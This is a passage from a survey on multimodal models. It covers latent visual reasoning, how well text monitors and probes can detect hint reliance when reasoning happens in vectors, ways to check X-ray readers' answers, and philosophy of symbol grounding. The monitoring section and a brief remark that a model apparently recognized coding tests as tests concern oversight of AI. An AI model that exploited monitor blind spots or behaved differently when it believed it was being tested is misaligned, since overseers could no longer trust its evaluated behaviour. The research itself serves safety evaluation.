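Some later designs use the vectors for more of the reasoning. In *UniVLR*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned the written reasoning into a picture, placed it next to the helper images on one canvas, and used the vision encoder's features of that canvas as training targets for the vectors. The trained model generates 12 vectors and then the answer, with no written reasoning, whereas several earlier methods write 190 to 270 reasoning tokens per question. UniVLR scored 68.9% on average across four benchmarks, higher than the other latent methods in the comparison.

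Changing UniVLR's vectors lowered its accuracy. On the part of HRBench-8K that requires comparing several objects, setting the vectors to zero reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. On the part about single objects, repeating the first vector at every step reduced it from 78.8% to 73.0%. Adding noise also lowered accuracy. These results suggest that the vectors contribute something, but the model kept most of its accuracy. Each part of the benchmark has only 100 samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these three changes used vectors from an unrelated image, which would help show whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the vectors were unlike those the model normally produces.

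Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, did away with target images. Their method, AMVL, learns two probability distributions over the vectors. The first, $p(Z \mid x)$, depends only on the image and question. The second, $q(Z \mid x, y)$, also depends on the correct answer $y$ and exists only during training. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{text loss} + \beta\, D(q \,\|\, p) + \gamma\, D(p \,\|\, q)$$

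where $D$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The term with $\beta$ adjusts only $p$, teaching it to produce the vectors that proved useful when the answer was known. A model that knows the answer could simply copy it into the vectors, which $p$ could never learn to do from the question alone. The term with $\gamma$ adjusts only $q$, and keeps it close to vectors that $p$ can produce.

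AMVL's vectors respond to the input. They changed more when the researchers scrambled the image than when they scrambled the text. For a question about a motorcycle's colour, hiding patches on or near the motorcycle changed the vectors most. This differs from what the other group found for Monet, LVR and Mirage. The evidence that AMVL's vectors affect its answers is weaker. Adding noise to the vectors as large as the model's own estimate of its uncertainty lowered accuracy on V\* from 84.3% to 82.2%, and by about 1 point on the two HRBench tests. Li, Gao and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. But the noise was mild, so accuracy could also have held up because the model hardly uses its vectors.

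AnchorSim is meant to make a model's answers depend on its visual vectors. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, first found that corrupting these vectors in four existing models changed their answers far less than corrupting their written reasoning usually did. They then added two training signals. The first penalizes the model when its predictions resemble those of a branch that doesn't receive the visual information. The second trains the model to match a slowly updated teacher that also receives the correct answer, so that the model learns to use the vectors well.

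AnchorSim averaged 62.4% across nine benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for the original model and 59.7% for a version trained on interleaved images and text. Training without the new signals therefore produced most of the improvement. Higher accuracy also can't show that the signals worked as intended, since Guo and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy may use latent mode in very different ways. Replacing AnchorSim's own vectors would test this more directly.

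The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zeroing UniVLR's vectors lowered its score by nearly 6 points on a selected part of one benchmark, while the 2.7-point maximum for MVH, ILVR and Monet is an average over four benchmarks. The models also differ in ways that should matter. Monet and LVR learned mostly from crops, which repeat what the image shows, while UniVLR's training targets include reasoning that appears nowhere in the input. Several of the earlier models also write text between their blocks of vectors, so the text can carry intermediate steps that UniVLR can only represent in its vectors. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would need to apply the same replacements to all of these models on the same questions.

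### Monitoring with and without words

If vectors take over more of the reasoning, monitors will have to work without text. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) measured how much the loss of text matters, using four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small text-only model. One version wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two reasoned in vectors. Of the last two, CODI was trained without a target for each vector, while SIM-CoT was trained to match each vector to one written step.

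As in Denamganaï's hint experiment, the monitors had to detect whether a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. The hints were always correct, because a wrong answer that matched the hint would usually be enough to show that the model had used it. Some models hardly used hints at first, so the researchers trained all the models to use them.

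They compared monitors that read text with probes that read the model's internal vectors at the answer. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the logit lens translated the reasoning vectors into text. The table gives each monitor's AUC on questions like those it was trained on, followed by its AUC on a different dataset for the same kind of task:

| Model | Arithmetic, text | Arithmetic, probe | Everyday questions, text | Everyday questions, probe |
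|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.53 |

On familiar questions, the type of task mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. In arithmetic, the model's last calculation contradicted its answer in 79% of the cases where it relied on a hint, compared with 4% of the others. On everyday questions, the model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, so the text is weaker evidence of hint reliance. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the cases with hint reliance and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from random examples, the text monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

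Access to the model's internals also helped, and probes were the best monitors in most settings. Training SIM-CoT to match its vectors to written steps did not make it easier to monitor. Its trained decoder turned every vector for the everyday questions into variations on "People", and it did worse than the logit lens on arithmetic.

Written and latent reasoning gave less similar results on new data. On everyday questions, the probe on SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, while the probe on the model with written reasoning fell only to 0.76. The models that reason in vectors may not have needed the vectors for these questions, since earlier studies found that removing them did not lower accuracy on similar tasks. If so, examining the vectors would be a poor way to find out what caused an answer.

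Written reasoning can also be monitored without labelled examples. The probes and most of the text monitors learned from examples labelled by running each question twice, so the researchers had to know in advance what to look for. A general-purpose language model that read the written arithmetic without such training reached an AUC of about 0.88. Unlike a probe trained to detect hints, it can also flag a problem that nobody has thought to label, such as a plan to sabotage a task, if the monitored model writes the plan down.

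## Checking outputs when the representations cannot be read

Most people who use a multimodal model can't inspect its vectors, because the company that runs it shows them only the answers. A hospital that wants a model to read chest X-rays can still test it by controlling the inputs and examining the outputs. Suppose the model is asked, "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall). It may answer correctly because it detects the air, or only because most of the patients in the test have the condition.

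### Comparing answers with an answer key

The simplest check is to ask questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. A high score shows that the model is usually right on questions like those in the test. It doesn't show what the answers depended on, or whether the model would answer the same question correctly a second time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how reliably models repeat a success. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strict score for a family is the probability that four runs drawn from the six are all correct, multiplied over its four questions:

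$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct runs on question $j$. If a model always gets three of the four questions right and gets the fourth right in five of six runs, its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. Among the top 12 models, most families with any wrong answers had them on just one of the four questions. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly answer a slightly different version of the same question.

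A language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounts (23%). Extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

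These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Answer keys also contain mistakes. In a late audit, the researchers discarded 115 of 251 families for problems such as ambiguous pictures and incorrect reference answers.

### Taking the image away

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four leading models could answer questions from six benchmarks with the images removed. (The study is unrelated to the latent-reasoning model called Mirage.) On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 48% without images and 76% with them.

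They also trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it did better than every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the way the questions were written.

A model's explanation may not reveal that the image is missing. *CheXthought* (2026) asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one, and every model reported signs of disease every time.

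GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and that it should guess. A test that includes these instructions can therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image.

One remedy is to delete every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image. Doing this with three models left 514 of the 2,000 questions in a medical benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% on the full set to 41.1% on the remainder. But some of the deleted questions probably needed the image, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be correct on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions.

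Removing the image also puts the model in a situation that it may never meet in ordinary use. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided this by swapping in another patient's X-ray. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they took each system's correct answers and counted how many changed after each of two swaps:

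| System | New patient has the opposite label | New patient has the same label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A perfect reader would change all its answers after the first swap and none after the second. Qwen's answers followed the finding to some extent. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, and LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. A language model that received no images scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On a subset where every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8%.

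### Editing one detail

A swap changes the whole patient, so it can't show which part of the X-ray the answer depends on. To find out, researchers change one detail and leave everything else alone.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to paint over lesions in X-rays, colonoscopy pictures and other scans. For comparison, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG), is

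$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{"absent"} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{"absent"} \mid \text{other area erased})$$

where "absent" also covers cases that the model refers to someone else. If a model answers "absent" for 50% of the first kind of image and 15% of the second, its ESG is 0.35. A model that always gives the same answer has an ESG of zero. So does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects signs of editing.

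Nine commercial models had ESGs between 0.27 and 0.47. They still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it. None of them reported a lesion when shown a blank grey image, so a test with blank images would not have revealed this problem.

Some erasures may have left traces of disease, which would make the models' answers reasonable. Specialists accepted 20 of 36 erasures, and on those 20 the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time.

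Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present and was still correct on 84.9% of the images with lesions. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy pictures, each pair from one patient, with a polyp in only one picture. It did no better on these than the model they had started from, so passing the edit test did not guarantee better performance on unedited images.

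Edits can also make a picture contradict what is usually true, for example by changing the number of wings on a bird. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the edited ones. In most of its errors on the edited images, GPT-5 described what is usually true instead of what the picture showed. The prompts deliberately mentioned the usual expectation, so ordinary questions may cause fewer errors.

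Giving the models a view cropped to the edited part raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's by 2.2. This fits the earlier finding that models often fail to use visual evidence they have encoded.

Good edits are hard to produce in quantity. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that an automatic pipeline succeeded on 86.6% of 5,079 attempts. Some conditions have no single spot to paint over. Gurram and colleagues left out 623 chest X-ray findings because they were too diffuse.

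### Asking in another format

Another check is to give a model the same information as an image, text or sound and compare its answers. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly from the picture. The share of questions with the same answer in all three formats ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

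Disagreement between formats reveals errors even without an answer key. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives different answers in different formats, at least one answer is wrong. GPT-5-mini's answers differed between formats on 9.3% of the questions, so its error rates in the three formats must add up to at least 9.3%, and at least one of those rates must be 3.1% or higher.

Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement also doesn't show that the model treats the formats alike in other situations. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models conflicting pieces of evidence and found that whether they favoured text or images depended on the dataset and the order of the inputs.

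Spoken questions can cause similar problems. In an example from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (2026), two models gave detailed, practical advice when an emergency question was typed, but a generic reply when the same question was given as audio.

This check works only for content that people can express in both formats. The hospital can ask about a pneumothorax in writing or aloud, but it can't supply the X-ray as text unless someone interprets it first.

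### From image to text and back

In a round-trip test, a model describes an image, an image generator draws a new one from the description, and the cycle repeats. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, compare this to the game of telephone. They mainly used GPT-4o to write the descriptions and DALL·E 3 to draw the pictures. For a pair of concepts $A$ and $B$, such as a cow and a cherry, they measured how often both were still present:

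$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of rounds in which both appear}}{\text{total number of rounds}}$$

If a pair of concepts goes through three games of five rounds and both concepts appear in nine of the 15 rounds, $F$ is 0.6. When a single concept was tested, it had disappeared or turned into something else after five rounds in 26.4% of cases. Of 400 pairs, 246 lost a concept at some point.

When content changes between rounds, either half of the system may have caused it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the description turned a cow into a pig, and in another, the generator drew a balloon instead of a cherry. Reading the text after each round shows which half introduced the error.

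A detail that reappears in the generated image may not have been in the description, because image generators fill in typical details. A test of whether colour is preserved should therefore start with an unusually coloured object, such as a blue banana. Two errors can also cancel out, as in the earlier example of swapping red and green.

### Using an independent tool

The hospital could also compare the model's answers with a CT scan, which shows the chest in much more detail, or with a second reader. Other outputs allow other tests, such as measuring an object whose length the model estimated, or comparing a robot's prediction with what its sensors later record.

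A second reader helps more when it makes different mistakes from the model. Suppose each misreads 10% of the X-rays. If their errors are independent, both misread the same X-ray only 1% of the time. If both miss the same faint cases, they agree on the wrong answer for all 10%, and comparing their answers reveals none of the errors.

Second readers also make mistakes. In the chest X-ray study, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. A disagreement with a radiologist therefore usually, but not always, means the system is wrong.

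Mathematical answers allow stronger checks. Suppose a picture shows the equations $A + B = 5$ and $A - B = 1$, and the model answers $A = 3$ and $B = 2$. Anyone can check this answer by substituting the numbers into the equations. For longer arguments, a proof checker can verify every step. However, if the model misreads the 5 as a 7 and answers $A = 4$ and $B = 3$, its answer is correct for the equations it wrote down. A checker that receives only the model's transcription will accept this answer, so someone still has to compare the transcription with the picture.

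### Knowing when not to answer

A system can also hold back answers that are likely to be wrong and pass those cases to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a warning signal flags 80 of the wrong answers and 135 of the correct ones. A person then handles 215 cases. The system gives the other 785 answers, of which 20 are wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to about 2.5%.

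Models seldom withhold a definite answer on their own. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, only 4% of wrong answers were noncommittal. A model's confidence can also mislead. Lotfinia and colleagues found that systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the region radiologists had marked than in correct answers that did not. A confidence threshold would therefore do little to filter out answers that ignored that region.

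A probe can produce the warning signal from the model's internal vectors without translating them into words. It needs access to those vectors, so usually only the developer can use it unless the model is open. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model was about to hallucinate, that is, describe something the image did not support. They used eight models and 10,000 image-question pairs. GPT-4 labelled the models' answers, and the probes received only vectors from before the first word of the answer.

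The best position was usually the end of the question. There, probes on the last layer had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for probes on the vision encoder's output. The results varied widely by subject:

| Type of question | Share of answers with hallucinations | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing attributes | 7.1% | 0.863 |
| Knowledge and identity | 21.2% | 0.694 |
| Time and video | 46.9% | 0.456 |

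The probe was worse than chance on questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated most. Even in its best category, it scored slightly below the overall average. Part of its success may therefore come from recognizing types of question that the models often get wrong, which helps less in telling good answers from bad ones within a type.

A probe can help predict an error without identifying its cause. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three models the same items as sound and as images. A probe could partly predict when the two answers would differ, but changing the models' internal vectors along the directions it used hardly affected the answers. Changing the vectors along the directions that encoded the answer, for only one of the two inputs, did make the answers differ. Developers could use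 the probe to flag likely disagreements, but editing the directions it uses would not fix them.

### Testing the explanations

Many systems give an explanation with their answer, such as a heatmap of the important parts of an X-ray or a list of key words from the doctor's notes. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that explaining each input separately can hide what the model did. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from the word "cough" alone, a separate heatmap will still highlight some part of the lungs, and a doctor may conclude that the model used the X-ray. The paper proposes three tests.

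The test of modality influence replaces one input, such as the X-ray, with a neutral one. Let $\Delta f$ be the resulting change in the model's output and $\Delta E$ the change in the explanation for that input. The explanation passes if

$$\Delta E \ge \alpha\, \Delta f - \beta$$

for fixed constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$. An explanation that stays the same when removing the X-ray greatly changes the diagnosis will fail, as long as $\beta$ is small. Agarwal also wants the test to expose models that ignore the X-ray, but the inequality doesn't do this. For such a model $\Delta f$ is zero, so any explanation satisfies it, including a heatmap full of bright spots. The test would also need an upper limit on $\Delta E$.

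The test of synergistic faithfulness uses the explanation to decide what to remove. If the explanation highlights the region of an X-ray that mattered, keeping only that region should barely change the output, and removing only that region should change it a lot. For example, a predicted probability of pneumonia might go from 0.90 to 0.88 when only the region is kept, and to 0.30 when only the region is removed. A correct explanation can still fail this test if the X-ray shows disease in both lungs and either lung would be enough for the diagnosis.

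The test of unified stability makes small changes to one input that don't affect its meaning, such as slightly altering the image or replacing a word with a synonym. The explanation should change only slightly, both for the altered input and for the other inputs. This test isn't enough on its own, because an explanation that never changes would pass it.

Agarwal's paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often explanations fail these tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran related tests on heatmaps from medical models, checking whether the heatmaps matched regions that radiologists had marked and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed them all. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026)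 describes a similar method for written explanations, which edits the things the explanation mentions and checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly.

### Three faults in a chest X-ray reader

Different checks catch different faults. The hospital's model might ignore the X-ray and answer from the question, report a pneumothorax whenever the image shows a chest drain (the tube doctors insert to treat one), or miss small pneumothoraces.

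| Check | Ignores the X-ray | Relies on the drain | Overlooks small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Caught if enough patients are healthy | Missed if nearly all the patients with a pneumothorax, and no others, have drains | Caught if the test includes small ones |
| Removing the X-ray | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Swapping X-rays | Caught | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| Erasing the pneumothorax | Caught | Caught | Lowers the score without showing why |
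| Typed and spoken questions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Round trip through a written report | Caught if the report ignores the X-ray too | Usually missed | Caught only by a very careful comparison |
| CT scan | Caught | Caught if some patients have a drain but no pneumothorax, or the reverse | Caught |
| Confidence or probe | Missed if the model is confident | Missed if the model is confident | Caught only if the signal is sensitive to small ones |

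The drain is the hardest of the three to catch because it is in the image and usually leads to the right answer. Swapping in a healthy patient's X-ray removes both the drain and the pneumothorax, so the model changes its answer as it should. Erasing only the pneumothorax leaves the drain in place, so a model that relies on the drain still reports a pneumothorax.

A CT scan of every patient would catch most errors, but it would make the X-ray reader largely pointless. The hospital can realistically scan only a sample, so it needs to know how much it can learn from that sample.

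### What a limited number of tests can establish

One objection to all of these checks is that they cover a limited number of cases. The model may fail on rare inputs that nobody tested, or behave differently when it is being tested. The usual reply is that tests don't need to cover every case to put a limit on the error rate for a stated range of inputs.

That limit is easy to calculate. If a model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests without an error is

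$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of passing 300 tests, so a model that passes all 300 probably has an error rate below 1%. As a rough rule, $n$ tests without an error support an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the error rate. A perfect score therefore does not rule out errors. Several models in Humanity's First Exam scored 100% when they needed only one correct answer in 16 attempts at each family, but with 136 families the 95% confidence interval extends down to 97.3%.

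The limit applies only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs in question and the answer key is right. For example, MedScope-4B had a low error rate on pictures with erased lesions, but this was weak evidence of how it would handle unedited colonoscopy pictures, which the tests did not cover.

Rare inputs are a problem even within the range. Suppose the model always fails on an unusual anatomy that one patient in 10,000 has. A random sample of 300 patients has only a 3% chance of including any of them. The hospital could test 300 such patients separately, which would give a limit of 1% for that group, but only if someone thought of the group in advance. Finding 300 of them by random sampling would take about 3 million patients.

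The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because the calculation assumes that the model treats test cases like real ones. Explanations from natural language autoencoders suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized some coding tests as tests, although that evidence is disputed. GPT-5.1 also answered differently when it had information that an image was missing. This shows that results can depend on how a test is presented, even without any intention to deceive.

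The hospital can avoid much of this problem by choosing the sample afterwards. The model reads every X-ray as part of normal work, and staff then pick 300 of its answers at random and check them against CT scans. The model can't behave differently on the chosen cases, since nobody has chosen them when it answers. If all 300 are right, the hospital can be fairly confident that the error rate during that period was below 1%.

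The reply therefore works for average error rates but is much weaker for rare and serious failures. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 cases would pass this audit 97% of the time. An audit of past answers also can't reveal a fault that has not yet been triggered, such as one that appears only when a report contains a particular phrase.

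## What it means for a representation to be grounded in sensory data

A hospital can check a model that reads X-rays against CT scans because the model's answers are about something outside it, a patient's lungs. Philosophers use the term "grounding" for the connection between a representation and what it is about, and they disagree about how a neural network could acquire it. Grounding also matters for inspecting representations, because someone who labels a vector "dog" assumes that the vector is related to dogs and not only to how people use the word.

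### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He imagined a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, and no entry connects a character to an actual horse or river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

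Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shapes that objects project onto a sensor, such as an eye or a camera. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Harnad expected neural networks to supply both, so on his view a vision encoder would provide much of the connection between symbols and the senses.

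Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, although it has never seen a coconut and doesn't know that "coconut" stands for anything.

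Bender and Koller thought that a question about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult, would expose the octopus. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways may never notice the switch. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from the castaways' interpretation of them.

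### Five senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve Harnad's problem. If a vector has meaning only through its relations to other vectors, it is in the same position as an entry in the Chinese dictionary. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Dog" and an actual dog |
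| Sensorimotor | A word and a sensory or motor representation in the same system | "Dog" and an internal image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two people make sure they mean the same thing by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. Harnad's solution links words to images inside the system, but it doesn't explain what makes those images about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects much of their argument but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

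When researchers use a lens to find that the visual token for an image patch is close to the word "clock", they have found a link between two representations inside the network. Even complete convergence between image and text representations would only link them to each other. To show that either representation is about clocks, researchers need evidence from outside the network.

### Causes and training history

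Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of representation. One is that the state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire. This causal condition is too weak on its own, because every effect carries information about its cause.

The other condition is that evolution, learning or training kept the state because the information it carries was useful to the system. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but evolution kept them because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges.

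Having a function makes error possible. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the edges of a triangle that nobody has drawn. An edge-detecting neuron that responds as if these edges were there misrepresents the picture, because its function is to respond to real edges.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model trained only on text can meet both conditions. People who have seen dogs wrote the text, so an indirect causal chain connects dogs to the model. Most people depend on a similar chain when they talk about enriched uranium, which they have never been near.

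One argument that models meet the historical condition relies on the later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people judge to be more accurate. This training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have grounded states, because grounding depends on the function of those states and doesn't require perfect accuracy.

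They suggest more cautiously that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed vectors that represent the board's state. When researchers edited these vectors to change a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

On this account, grounding depends on a network's history, so two networks with identical parameters can differ in grounding. If a newly initialized network happened to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one, it would have no grounded states, because nothing had selected them for any purpose. Yet every lens, probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks. To establish grounding in this sense, an inspector therefore needs to know something about how a network was trained, as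 well as what its vectors are.

### Why adding images may not be enough

On the same account, a text-only model can be grounded, and training on images does not guarantee grounding, because grounding depends on what the training rewarded. CLIP's training rewards matching images with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear standard of success beyond the match. Some models, such as GLM-5.2, connect a vision encoder to an already trained language model through a projector. Coelho Mollo and Millière think any referential grounding in such models comes from the language model.

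Their verdict on CLIP seems too harsh by their own standard. Othello-GPT's vectors for the board also arose because they helped with a narrow task, predicting the next move. CLIP's loss falls when its image vectors distinguish dogs from cats, so training favours vectors that carry this information. Captions can be wrong, whereas the game records always obey the rules of Othello, but wrong captions would make CLIP's grounding imprecise, not absent. For example, if many captions called wolves "dogs", training would reward CLIP for doing the same.

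Projectors raise a similar difficulty, because the caption loss favours visual tokens that help the language model name what is in the photograph. This looks like the kind of selection the account requires. The more general point still holds despite these objections, since training may not have rewarded a model for using the images it receives. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer robot models as more interesting cases, because their training depends on whether their actions succeed.

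### Whether borrowed grounding counts

The most serious objection to grounding in text-only models is that their connection to the world depends on people. Cojocariu notes that theories based on selection became credible by explaining animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects a language model for producing acceptable sentences. If all the people rating its answers held the same false belief about uranium, training would reward the model for repeating it. The internal states selected by training would then seem to track the raters' opinions about uranium rather than uranium itself.

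Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that dependence on other people explains how a representation got its meaning, but doesn't show that it has none. A student who learns about uranium from a mistaken textbook has false beliefs that are still about uranium. However, the student could later measure a sample, while a model that receives only text always depends on someone else's account. They acknowledge in their blog post that this complete dependence is a substantial difference between such models and biological systems.

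The objection is weaker for models that receive images. If a model calls a brown dog black, a rater can look at the same photograph and mark the answer wrong, no matter how common black dogs are in text. The rater still makes the judgement, but both the rater and the model have information about that particular dog from the photograph.

Another philosopher, Grindrod, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively small part of training, could decide whether a model's states are about anything, when most of the model's abilities come from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's abilities don't determine whether its states are about anything. Some simple animals have states that are about things in their surroundings, and a system could in principle produce impressive text without having any such states.

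A thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it, as a reader objects in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, but they don't claim that grounded states bring understanding or a mind. The drawback is that grounding becomes a fairly modest property. Another reader points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, the devices that hold a machine at a set speed or temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, these states may have to count as grounded too.

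Someone checking a model can usefully test whether its representations track sensory data. They can do this without settling whether the model understands what it represents, just as they can compare two thermometers' readings without settling whether either one understands heat.

Cojocariu also argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. Tests with images, however, can go beyond language. If researchers swap one patient's X-ray for another's without changing the question, a consistent change in the answer shows that the answer depends on the X-ray. This would not satisfy Cojocariu, who thinks that grounding requires an organism's experience of the world.

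### What sensory training adds

Researchers can also ask whether training on images brings a model's concepts closer to people's. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if grounded and ungrounded representations do not differ measurably, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for explaining human behaviour.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such a difference using about 4,442 words. People had already rated these words on seven general dimensions, such as how pleasant or easy to imagine something is. They had also rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, such as experiencing a flower by smelling it, and through actions with five parts of the body.

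The researchers gave the same instructions to two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. They then compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table shows on how many dimensions there was no sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other:

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
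|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and movement dimension. Gemini did too, so adding images does not guarantee humanlike ratings, even for vision.

Xu and colleagues next tested whether GPT-4 and Gemini had improved most on dimensions related to vision. For each dimension, they measured how strongly people's ratings correlated with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. They compared these values with the difference in agreement between each pair of models:

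$$\text{change} = \operatorname{artanh}(r_{\text{with images}}) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_{\text{text only}})$$

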